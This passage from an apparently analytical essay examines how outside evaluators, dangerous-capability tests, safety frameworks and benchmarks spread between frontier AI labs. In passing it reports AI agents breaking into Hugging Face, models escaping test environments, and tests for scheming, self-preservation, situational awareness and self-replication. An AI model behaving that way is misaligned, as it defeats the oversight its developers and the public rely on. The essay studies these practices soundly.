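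Competition law is another obstacle. Amodei has worried that cooperation between leading labs could break it. According to SBS, paying customers filed a class action on 20 September 2026 over the labs' apparent agreement to slow down. The Center for AI Safety thinks the regular meetings promised in the White House accord might ease this worry. If so, contact between the labs may have become easier in late 2026, and a 2025 map of their ties would be out of date.

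### Who tests whose models

Evaluators can also connect labs. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared what eight labs had each disclosed about outside testing of a recent model.

| Lab and model | Outside evaluators named |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, Microsoft's red team |
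| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Used outside evaluators but didn't name them |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Used outside evaluators but didn't name them |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned |

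A simple measure of overlap is the number of evaluators that two labs share, divided by the number that either of them uses:

overlap = shared evaluators / all evaluators used by either lab

OpenAI and Anthropic both named the UK institute and Apollo, two of the nine organizations that either lab named, so their overlap is 22%. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named only a research academy under China's industry ministry, so it has no overlap with OpenAI.

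Anthropic named only two evaluators, and both also worked for OpenAI, so 22% is the highest the figure could be, even though it looks low. When one lab's list is much longer than the other's, the measure mostly reflects the difference in length.

It also gives every engagement equal weight. Apollo looked for deceptive behaviour in both labs' models, but the UK institute tested Anthropic's model for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation, and OpenAI's for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities. If we count an evaluator as shared only when it did the same kind of work for both labs, the overlap falls to one out of ten.

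The overlap also depends on the date. METR has since tested the model underlying Claude Mythos 5.2. Adding METR to Anthropic's list, and leaving OpenAI's as it was, raises the overlap to 3/9. But in late 2026 OpenAI signed closer-access agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The first evaluator Anthropic named for a similar role was the consultancy Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If only those engagements are counted, the overlap is 0/5.

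The biggest limitation is that some evaluators' names are missing. We can't calculate Google's overlap with any other lab, and a blank for Meta or DeepSeek doesn't prove that nobody tested their models. The measure counts only the shared evaluators that labs disclose, so labs that disclose more will look better connected, relative to the others, than they are.

### Go-between or sign of position

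If two labs hire the same evaluator, the evaluator may pass methods between them. Or the labs may have hired it because they are in the same position and have the same needs.

Apollo is the best example of a go-between. It helped OpenAI design the scheming scenarios that OpenAI then ran on Anthropic's models, and Bowman and colleagues thank Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn for helping to arrange the exercise. Apollo also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release that autumn, so Apollo's staff were in contact with both companies about the same kind of test within a few months.

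METR has also had an unusually close view of both OpenAI and Anthropic. It documented the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and was investigating incidents at Anthropic by October 2026, according to Tom's Guide.

Confidentiality rules make it harder for evaluators to tell one lab what another does. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's evaluators work under nondisclosure agreements before a release and need the company's approval to publish what they found in that period. Several labs also promise not to keep the evaluators' prompts or the models' answers. These rules don't stop an evaluator from improving its own test while working with one lab and then offering the better version to the next.

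The argument that labs hold similar positions, rather than being in contact, is strongest for their ties to government institutes. The UK institute tests models that might be dangerous, so it deals with the labs that build the most capable ones. If it tests models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, that may show only that both are leading labs.

Several labs may use the same private evaluator because few organisations can do this work. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA. If they all look for one at once, several may choose the same firm without consulting one another.

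Labs might also hire a respected evaluator to look as careful as their rivals, but this works only if customers and regulators know who the evaluator is. Google and xAI didn't name theirs, which suggests that they wanted the results more than the reputation, unless the evaluators asked for anonymity.

Labs can also influence evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power in which evaluators work without uniform rules and may have conflicts of interest. OpenAI has the final say on which parts of an evaluator's report go into its system cards. Similar descriptions of an evaluator's work in two labs' cards may therefore reflect what the companies are willing to publish as much as what the evaluator did.

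Private specialists such as Apollo and METR have worked with several labs on closely related tests, so I expect them to carry methods between labs more often than government institutes do.

### When shared tests go wrong

A shared supplier can spread faults as well as good methods. Pattern Labs, which tested GPT-5's ability to carry out cyberattacks, is now called Irregular. In 2026 Meta and Google both acknowledged incidents in tests run with Irregular.

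These acknowledgements revealed ties that the labs' earlier disclosures had not. In the late 2025 comparison, Google hadn't named its evaluators and Meta hadn't mentioned any. The two labs may have started working with Irregular only afterward, but a researcher who relied on the comparison would have recorded no shared evaluator.

A shared mistake can be better evidence of a common source than a shared method is. Two labs may independently arrive at the same sensible way of testing a model, but they are less likely to make the same peculiar mistake. Editors of ancient texts use shared copying errors to work out which manuscripts descend from which. If the same incorrect setting caused the incidents at Meta and Google, that would be strong evidence that the test environment came from Irregular, but it wouldn't show that either lab had influenced the other.

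However, sharing a supplier doesn't prove that the supplier was at fault. OpenAI and Anthropic also had models get out of test environments in 2026, according to Tom's Guide, and all of these incidents may have happened because models had become too capable for the usual precautions. Showing that Irregular spread a fault would require evidence of either the same technical cause at several clients or a higher rate of incidents among its clients than among comparable labs.

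Even a higher rate could mislead, because labs choose when to disclose incidents. ITPro writes that the Hugging Face breach prompted a wave of similar admissions. Incidents that became public around the same time may therefore have happened months apart, and the labs may have followed one another in disclosing them.

### Too few labs to separate the explanations

The leading labs are both similar and connected. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) describes an intense rivalry between the two companies. Microsoft has invested in both. According to Ehsan, it owns about 27% of OpenAI and gained $3.2 billion on its investment in Anthropic. Google competes with both labs, belongs to the same industry bodies and has invested in Anthropic. Cohesion and structural equivalence therefore both predict that when one of these three labs adopts a test, another will follow.

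There are also very few labs. Burt had 125 doctors, and the effect of structural equivalence had a t-value of 3.8. If the labs that matter are the twelve whose safety policies METR compared, an effect of the same size would give a much smaller value, because t grows roughly with the square root of the sample:

3.8 × √(12/125) ≈ 1.2

This is well below the usual threshold of about 2. As a rough guide, if the true correlation between labs' adoption dates and their norm were 0.32, a study of twelve labs would have about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would require about 74 labs, far more than exist at the frontier.

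The overlap between contact and position makes this worse. When a regression includes two predictors with a correlation of r, the standard error of each coefficient grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

In the ISO 9000 study, contact and structural equivalence had a correlation of 0.75. The same correlation among twelve labs would divide the expected t-value by 1.5, lowering it from 1.2 to 0.8. A correlation of 0.9, which is quite possible among labs that all know each other, would lower it to 0.5.

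Twelve labs form 66 pairs, but these are not 66 independent observations. OpenAI, for example, appears in eleven of them, so any unusual habit it has will affect all eleven. Studying many different practices would help more, though a lab that is slow to adopt one test may be slow to adopt them all.

It makes more sense to study pairs of labs that are alike but have little contact. xAI and OpenAI were a possible example until the White House accord. Both are American companies with general-purpose chatbots, and xAI isn't in the Frontier Model Forum. Still, the two are connected, because Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI before founding xAI, and engineers move between companies in the same city.

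American and Chinese labs have less contact with each other. None of the Chinese labs belongs to the Forum, and Z.ai shared no named evaluator with OpenAI or Anthropic. But Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments alongside the American labs in 2024, and researchers from both countries attend the same conferences.

Chinese and American labs are alike only in some respects. They may offer nearly the same product, but they have different regulators and mostly different investors and customers. That makes them closer to role equivalent, in Guler and colleagues' sense, than to structurally equivalent in Burt's. Chinese labs that compete with American ones for the same software developers in other countries would come closest to structural equivalence.

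Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators had tested its models for situational awareness, scheming and the ability to carry out cyberattacks before it deployed them widely within the company. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo and others have tested for much the same things at OpenAI and Anthropic, but Z.ai had no named evaluator in common with either lab.

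This counts somewhat against the idea that such tests spread only through close contact. Whether it supports rivalry is less clear, because Z.ai may have followed evaluators' published research and paid little attention to OpenAI. The information also comes from Z.ai's own survey answers, which don't include the dates it first ran each test. With those dates, we could check whether Z.ai adopted the tests only after American labs or evaluators described them publicly, or early enough to suggest contact.

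## How did dangerous-capability tests and safety frameworks pass from lab to lab?

Unlike Z.ai's tests, the earliest dangerous-capability evaluations of American models have public dates. In early 2023, a small nonprofit team called ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested both OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's website, the team posted an update about the work on 17 March 2023, the same week the companies released the models.

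In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could keep itself going without human help. They used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for a model's combined ability to acquire resources, copy itself, and adapt to new obstacles. They connected language models to software tools and gave them 12 tasks that would require such abilities.

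According to *ARC Evals new report*, casual users were very unlikely to get those versions of GPT-4 and Claude close to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) unless they could train the models further. Performance also depended heavily on the prompts and the software around the model, so another lab would have needed more than the list of tasks to repeat the test well.

OpenAI and Anthropic thus received much the same evaluation from ARC Evals at about the same time. Neither lab can have copied it from a published method, because ARC Evals ran its first tests before it published its first report on them. The obvious explanation is that both labs were in contact with ARC Evals, and two of its leading figures, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, had previously worked at OpenAI. But this doesn't show that the two labs influenced each other. ARC Evals may also have approached them because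 they had some of the most capable models, in which case their similar positions led to the contact.

In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities. They argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and use the results to decide whether to train and release models. People at the three leading labs were therefore working together on this before any of the labs had published a safety framework. But anyone could read the paper once it was out, so a lab's later interest in such tests is weaker evidence of direct contact.

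### Two biology tests

LAB-Bench is a set of biology research questions that the nonprofit FutureHouse released in 2024. Anthropic ran it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI adapted ProtocolQA, the part about laboratory protocols, into an open-ended version, which it still listed for GPT-Rosalind-6 in 2026. A Chinese framework recommended LAB-Bench in July 2025.

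The test was public, so the labs could use it without ties to FutureHouse or to each other. They may have copied one another, or they may have independently picked a convenient benchmark.

OpenAI got SecureBio's virology questions from SecureBio itself rather than from the paper about them. In December 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 model reported results on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, apparently an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio and its co-authors didn't publish their paper on the VCT until April 2025.

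By June 2026, Anthropic was using the VCT as one of the tests for its lower biological threshold, and SecureBio ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that autumn. SecureBio also helped xAI develop an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. SecureBio has therefore supplied biology tests to at least three rival labs, including xAI, which is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum.

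This fits the prediction that unpublished tests spread through contact, while public ones can spread without it. Still, a lab may have gone to SecureBio because a rival already had, and the public record doesn't show when Anthropic or xAI first approached it.

Labs used different decision rules even when their tests came from the same source. xAI's rule was to deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions. This tests how well a model refuses, whereas Anthropic used the VCT to find out how much its models knew.

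### From one framework to twelve

Safety frameworks are easier to date than tests because companies publish them as separate documents. Anthropic released the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. The policy required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't take the precautions in time.

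Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its help, especially with tests of autonomy, and credited it with originating the broader framework that "inspired our approach". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* described the company's commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and also mentioned emerging government policy.

ARC Evals set out its own view in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), dated 26 September, a week after Anthropic's release. By then ARC Evals had been "consulting with several parties" on such policies, according to *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*. Anthropic had therefore adopted the idea before ARC Evals, which originated it, published a full explanation. This is the clearest case of contact in the history of the frameworks, because Anthropic named ARC Evals as its source.

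Anthropic hoped that competition would spread the idea. It wrote in its announcement that competition might create a "race to the top" on safety if other leading labs adopted the system. The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) added that the governance of AI risks should be "exportable".

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of every framework and their dates. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework 90 days after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework 151 days after OpenAI's. Days later, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025 (Pistillo, 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*).

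The Korean internet company Naver and the American coding start-up Magic published frameworks that summer. No new developer published one for the next seven months, and then seven did within 15 days.

In the table, the choice of closest rival is a judgement based on products and customers. "Deadline" means the promise made in Seoul explains the date better than contact or rivalry does.

| Developer | First framework | Known ties to METR or other developers | Closest rival | Outside obligation | Best explanation |
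|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 Sep 2023 | ARC Evals advised it | OpenAI, 3 months later | None | Contact |
| OpenAI | 18 Dec 2023 | ARC Evals tested GPT-4; Forum member with Anthropic | Anthropic, 3 months earlier | None | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Google in Forum; joint paper with OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC | OpenAI, 5 months earlier | Seoul promise days away | Unclear |
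| Naver | 17 Jun 2024 | Unknown | No Korean rival had published | Seoul promise | Seoul promise |
| Magic | 2 Jul 2024 | Unknown | OpenAI, 6 months earlier | Not in the original Seoul group | Unclear |
| Meta | 3 Feb 2025 | Forum | Google DeepMind, 9 months earlier | Paris deadline | Deadline |
| G42 | 6 Feb 2025 | Microsoft is an investor | Technology Innovation Institute, none by Dec 2025 | Paris deadline | Deadline |
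| Microsoft | 8 Feb 2025 | Forum; investor in OpenAI | Google DeepMind, 9 months earlier | Paris deadline | Deadline |
| Amazon | 9 Feb 2025 | Forum; investor in Anthropic | Microsoft, 1 day earlier | Paris deadline | Deadline |
| xAI | 10 Feb 2025 (draft) | Musk co-founded OpenAI | OpenAI, 14 months earlier | Paris deadline | Deadline |
| Cohere | About 11 Feb 2025 | Unknown | Mistral, none by Dec 2025 | Paris deadline | Deadline |
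| NVIDIA | 17 Feb 2025 | Unknown | No rival chipmaker had published | Joined the Seoul promise later | Deadline |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Jul 2025 | None known with METR | No Chinese rival had published | None known | Published work |

Direct contact and imitation of similar labs could each explain why OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic. The two companies competed, belonged to the same industry forum and had worked with the same evaluator. But OpenAI may have begun its framework before it saw Anthropic's, since a company might need about three months to write one. The same uncertainty applies to Google DeepMind's framework, which an approaching summit may also have prompted.

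Naver published its safety framework eight months before it had to, but only a month after its government co-hosted the Seoul summit. Magic is a more interesting case because it wasn't among the original 16 signatories and had no known obligation to publish when it did. It did, however, compete with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding.

Seven of the twelve companies published their frameworks within a period less than 3% as long as the gap between Anthropic's and NVIDIA's. Neither direct contact nor imitation of similar labs explains this clustering well, as Amazon's case shows. Burt's adoption norm estimates when a company would adopt a practice from when the companies that influence it did. If Amazon had given equal weight to the other five members of the Frontier Model Forum, its norm would have been mid-June 2024. If it had followed its cloud rivals Microsoft and Google instead, the norm would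 have been late September 2024. Amazon published its framework on 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit opened.

Microsoft and Meta presumably had their own habits, yet they published their frameworks in the same week as Amazon. This weakens the case for closing either gap with a fuller model that treats Amazon as a naturally slow adopter. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI but published almost 14 months after OpenAI did, so neither close contact nor competition seems to have hurried it.

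### Who kept the promise

The deadline explains when companies published their frameworks, but not why some never published one. Four companies later joined the original 16, and by December 2025 eight of the 20 had published no framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six of them: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

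Leaving out these companies, like leaving out the doctors who never adopted tetracycline, would make either explanation look stronger than it is.

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with six of the 14 other signatories. If the twelve publishers had been chosen at random, the chance of including all six members would have been about 2%. This favours direct contact over imitation as the explanation, although the members are also among the biggest companies, with the most public attention and the most staff to write policies. Companies that take AI risks seriously may also be more likely both to join the Forum and to publish a framework.

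The lack of a framework at some labs is evidence against rivalry as a reason frameworks spread. Cohere and Mistral both sell language models to businesses and governments, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are both based in Abu Dhabi. Cohere and G42 published frameworks, but ten months later Mistral and the institute still had not. If failing to match a rival had hurt them, they should have published their own soon after. Perhaps their customers didn't care whether they had a framework, in which case rivalry gave them no reason to publish one.

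Since then, developers have mostly revised existing frameworks. Zhu covers versions up to July 2026 and still counts twelve developers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading labs published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so laws may explain much of the recent activity.

### Shared structure and wording

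Shared text, especially unusual wording, can be better evidence of copying than dates are. METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks also shows which parts the companies left out.

| Element | Frameworks with it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
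| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Drawing out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The element most often missing is drawing out a model's full capabilities, which requires a great deal of unwritten skill. The second is a promise to halt development, which could be very expensive to keep. Both results fit the idea that practices spread less easily when they depend on know-how or provoke controversy. But NVIDIA and Cohere concentrated on risks in particular uses of AI, and a company that isn't worried about catastrophe has little reason to promise to halt development over it.

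The six Forum members had an average of 8.8 of the nine elements, compared with 6.0 for the other six companies. This again suggests spread through direct contact, but the comparison favours the early adopters. When METR first drew up its common elements in August 2024, it based them on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so its checklist partly measures how closely a framework resembles theirs.

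G42 isn't a Forum member, yet its framework had all nine elements. A company can evidently reproduce the full structure without being a member, whether from published documents or with outside help.

Several companies also define biological danger in similar terms. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping novices create known threats, and its higher Critical threshold covers helping experts create new ones. Magic, Microsoft and G42 also distinguish between helping people with limited skills and making new weapons possible. The companies may have copied one another, but biosecurity specialists advising them separately could easily have suggested the same distinction.

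More distinctive wording appears in the thresholds for AI research. Magic's policy of July 2024 refers to a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which METR quotes, has almost the same phrase, without the word "compute". The two companies are unlikely to have chosen this wording independently.

The dates make it hard to say that Magic copied Anthropic's 2025 text, and Anthropic had little reason to imitate a small start-up. Both may have taken the phrase from an earlier draft or from the same adviser. The adviser could plausibly have been METR, because Magic's policy also lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation", METR's term, as a threat. OpenAI also used the term in its April 2025 framework. By then the term had been public for well over a year, so using it doesn't prove contact with METR.

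METR also helps companies write these documents. Its *Published company policies* offers example drafts and invites labs to get in touch for support. Two frameworks could therefore share a structure because both companies started from the same METR draft, even if neither had looked at the other's framework.

Microsoft's framework resembles the first version of OpenAI's in its risk grades and its rule for deployment. OpenAI graded a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed deployment only if the risk was medium or below after safeguards. In February 2025 Microsoft copied, or at least matched, both the grades and the rule. Two months later OpenAI revised its framework and kept only the High and Critical thresholds.

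If the two companies had coordinated closely on their frameworks, Microsoft might have known that the scale was about to change. The match therefore looks slightly more like imitation of a published document than a result of recent discussion. But Microsoft may have settled its text months earlier, and people at the two companies had many chances to talk.

xAI provides the plainest example of borrowing from a rival. It measures sycophancy with a method that, as its framework acknowledges, Anthropic introduced. xAI wasn't in the Forum and needed no help from Anthropic to use a published method. It shows that an instrument can pass between rivals without contact, although xAI might have chosen the method for its quality without caring who had invented it.

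Labs have yet to copy many of their peers' safety practices. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that adopted every leading practice its peers already use would score 54%, three times the median score.

### The Chinese frameworks

Chinese labs are a useful comparison because they have weaker ties to American ones. The three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, had not published frameworks by December 2025. If frameworks spread through direct contact, those weaker ties might be the reason. Rivalry would produce the same result if Chinese companies compare themselves mainly with one another, since none of their Chinese rivals had published a framework either.

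Chinese companies did adopt something similar as a group. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the companies promised to assess models before release and to test them for as long as they are in use, including by red-teaming. The companies updated the commitments in July 2025 to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more signed.

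The companies signed seven months after Seoul, so the organisers could have followed the international example. Because the companies signed together under one alliance, the shared date doesn't show whether one persuaded another. The case resembles the February 2025 cluster, except that the shared timing came from an industry body rather than a summit deadline.

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published the closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. When a model approaches a yellow line, its developer should add protection and oversight. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

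The framework's biology tests include LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio, which the Shanghai team took from published American work. Zhang and colleagues describe countries as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks and how to manage them, which may be true of the governments but doesn't describe the tests well. A November 2025 report from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also referred to existing frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers.

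So Chinese organisations have learned from foreign practice without close ties to the labs that started it. Some contact may have come through researchers instead. In September 2024 the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese experts joined an international group in calling for preparation for AI emergencies.

The Chinese case offers less support for rivalry as an explanation. The Shanghai AI Laboratory meant its framework as an example for other developers, and it didn't need to win customers from OpenAI. The team may just have wanted a sensible framework and looked for the best published ones.

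What happened inside the companies is harder to judge. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks but has not published the results. METR's first tests in 2023 also covered self-replication. DeepSeek could have read about those tests at any time since, but we don't know when it first ran its own, so we can't rule out more direct contact.

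### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some frameworks include clauses that link a company's precautions directly to what other developers do. These clauses are unusually good evidence that labs watch their rivals, because the companies put them in writing.

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic added a footnote saying it might lower the safeguards it required of itself if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small. OpenAI introduced a similar provision in April 2025. According to Zhu, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones.

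Google DeepMind followed in September 2025. Its revised framework let the company consider how much risk a model would add to the risk that competitors' models already posed. The company could also judge its security for a model's weights acceptable if it matched the security "applied to other models with similar capabilities".

These three labs are close competitors, and a lab bound by strict rules could lose business to one without them. Rivalry therefore explains why each would want such a clause, but not how the idea reached them. The labs had plenty of contact and could also read each other's policies, so the idea could have spread either way. Each lab may also have come up with it independently, since any company considering strict rules would ask what happens if its competitors don't adopt them.

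G42 refers to other companies' models for a different reason. It presumes that its own model is below a danger threshold if the model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have definitively judged to be below that threshold. This saves a smaller developer from repeating expensive tests, but if the outside evaluation was wrong, G42 could misjudge its own model without having run the faulty test.

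Clauses that let a lab loosen its safeguards when a rival does could set off a chain reaction like those Granovetter described. Suppose three labs would each lower their safeguards if one competitor did so first. All three would stay strict on their own, but a new competitor with weak safeguards could give each of them a reason to relax. The real clauses leave labs more discretion than this, and a lab may choose not to loosen its safeguards even when it is allowed to.

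Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced a policy that had required it to pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide. The first version of that policy was even stricter. It made a general commitment to pause whenever Anthropic's ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights in some circumstances. It said it wanted promises it could realistically keep by itself, and separately listed what it thought the whole industry should do.

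Anthropic had hoped to start a race to the top, but it had thus made its most demanding promise, the commitment to pause, depend on being ahead. This fits the rivalry explanation, though the effect of rivalry was less encouraging than Anthropic had imagined in 2023. If the other leading labs had adopted and kept equally strict commitments to pause, Anthropic would have risked less by keeping its own.

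It is less clear that rivals have copied this relaxation. Meta loosened its framework on 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic. It had promised not to release a model at its "high" risk level, but now allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. OpenAI's and Amazon's frameworks already allowed comparable models to be deployed with adequate safeguards. Meta was therefore moving closer to its rivals' rules, and may have planned the change before Anthropic announced its own.

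Microsoft's February 2026 revision reduced its regular reviews from every six months to every twelve, citing legal requirements. xAI's June 2026 revision replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with a general judgement about acceptable risk. Neither change resembles Anthropic's new condition on pausing.

Google DeepMind moved mostly in the other direction. Zhu found that its April 2026 revision strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still in its second version when Zhu's record ended in July. Across all the revisions Zhu traced, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, so loosening is common. But the changes differ so much in kind and timing that most can't be copies of Anthropic's.

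## Do labs report the benchmarks that their rivals report?

Imitation is easiest to see in benchmarks, because labs publish their scores, usually next to their rivals' scores. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it also gave figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Many benchmarks are free to download, so a lab can copy a rival's choice of test without talking to anyone there.

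These tables also create the pressure that Burt's theory of rivalry depends on. If customers compare two models on a coding test and one lab has no score, that lab has a reason to run the test. But a rival's score in Anthropic's table doesn't show that the rival adopted the test, since Anthropic may have run it on the rival's model or taken the figure from a public leaderboard. A lab therefore counts as having adopted a test only if it publishes scores for its own models.

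Contact still plays some part. Mercor, a company that makes benchmarks, tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026 and reported the scores in *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). A benchmark maker that deals with several labs could introduce the same test to all of them, as a third-party evaluator could.

### Benchmarks that at least two labs cite

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest thing to a census of shared benchmarks, although its purpose was to find faulty tasks. The team used an AI agent to check 168 benchmarks. To decide which mattered most, they started with the release reports for five models: Anthropic's Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and three Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax's M2.7.

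They listed every benchmark in the headline tables, merged different names for the same test, and kept those that at least two of the five reports cited. Then they removed duplicates and tests outside the audit's scope. They also added benchmarks from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

Several well-known tests in the audit were not NeurIPS 2025 papers, so they were presumably included because at least two labs cited them. They include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level academic questions), and two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The five labs released their models between 5 March and 20 April 2026, so American and Chinese labs were probably reporting some of the same tests within about six weeks of each other. This isn't certain, because the two labs citing a test could be from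 the same country. Of the ten possible pairs of labs, six are mixed, three are Chinese and one is American.

Wang and colleagues justify their rule by assuming that a benchmark is important evidence of capability if several developers "independently chose" it. That is a reasonable way to pick tests for an audit, but it assumes that labs don't copy each other, which is the question here. If one lab cites a benchmark because another did, the two citations may reflect only one independent decision.

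A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the five labs has a 10% chance of choosing some mediocre benchmark and pays no attention to the others. The chance that at least two choose it is

1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 8%

Now suppose that whenever one lab chooses a benchmark, another copies it. The benchmark then passes the rule if even one lab picks it, and the chance of that is

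1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If labs copied their rivals' choice of benchmarks, a mediocre test would be five times as likely to look important. Their choices could also be correlated without copying, for example because their customers ask about the same tests.

A lab that copies a rival's benchmark also copies the benchmark's faults. Wang and colleagues used an agent to check tasks from all 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major problems, such as missing instructions or wrong answers, in 25.7% of the tasks it checked. They then reviewed 56 of these findings by hand and fully confirmed 73% of them.

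### How much do the newest tables overlap?

Overlap in benchmarks can be measured in the same way as overlap in evaluators, by dividing the number that both labs report by the number that either reports. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, published accounts name seven tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leads with FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench. The Next Web (2026) adds Terminal-Bench 4.0, and the blog of Vellum, a software company, adds Agents' Last Exam, OSWorld 2.0 and ScreenSpot-Pro.

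Hindustan Times and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) name six benchmarks for Claude Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2: FrontierSWE v2, AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench-Science, RoboDojo, OSWorld 2.1 and Humanity's Last Exam.

No test appears in both lists in the same version, so the overlap is 0 of 13. If we treat the two versions of OSWorld as one test, and Terminal-Bench-Science as a version of Terminal-Bench, the labs share 2 of 11, or 18%. These lists contain only the scores that companies and journalists picked out, so the overlap between the full tables may well be higher.

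Comparing the benchmarks Anthropic reports for its different models is useful. CodingFleet, a secondary source, copied ten rows from Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The ten rows cover nine tests because Humanity's Last Exam appears twice, with and without tools.

| Lists compared | Same test and version | Same test, any version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September, and Anthropic, November | 0/13 = 0% | 2/11 = 18% |
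| Anthropic, June, and Anthropic, November | 1/14 = 7% | 3/12 = 25% |

Anthropic's two lists overlap only slightly more than its November list overlaps with OpenAI's. Labs replace their benchmarks so quickly that two labs could copy each other faithfully and still show little overlap if they released their models a few months apart. A fair comparison needs models released at about the same time and, ideally, scores taken from the same type of document. Agentpedia, for instance, reports Fable 5 scores on Toolathlon, MCP Atlas and other tests that aren't among CodingFleet's ten rows.

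### An American pair and an American–Chinese pair

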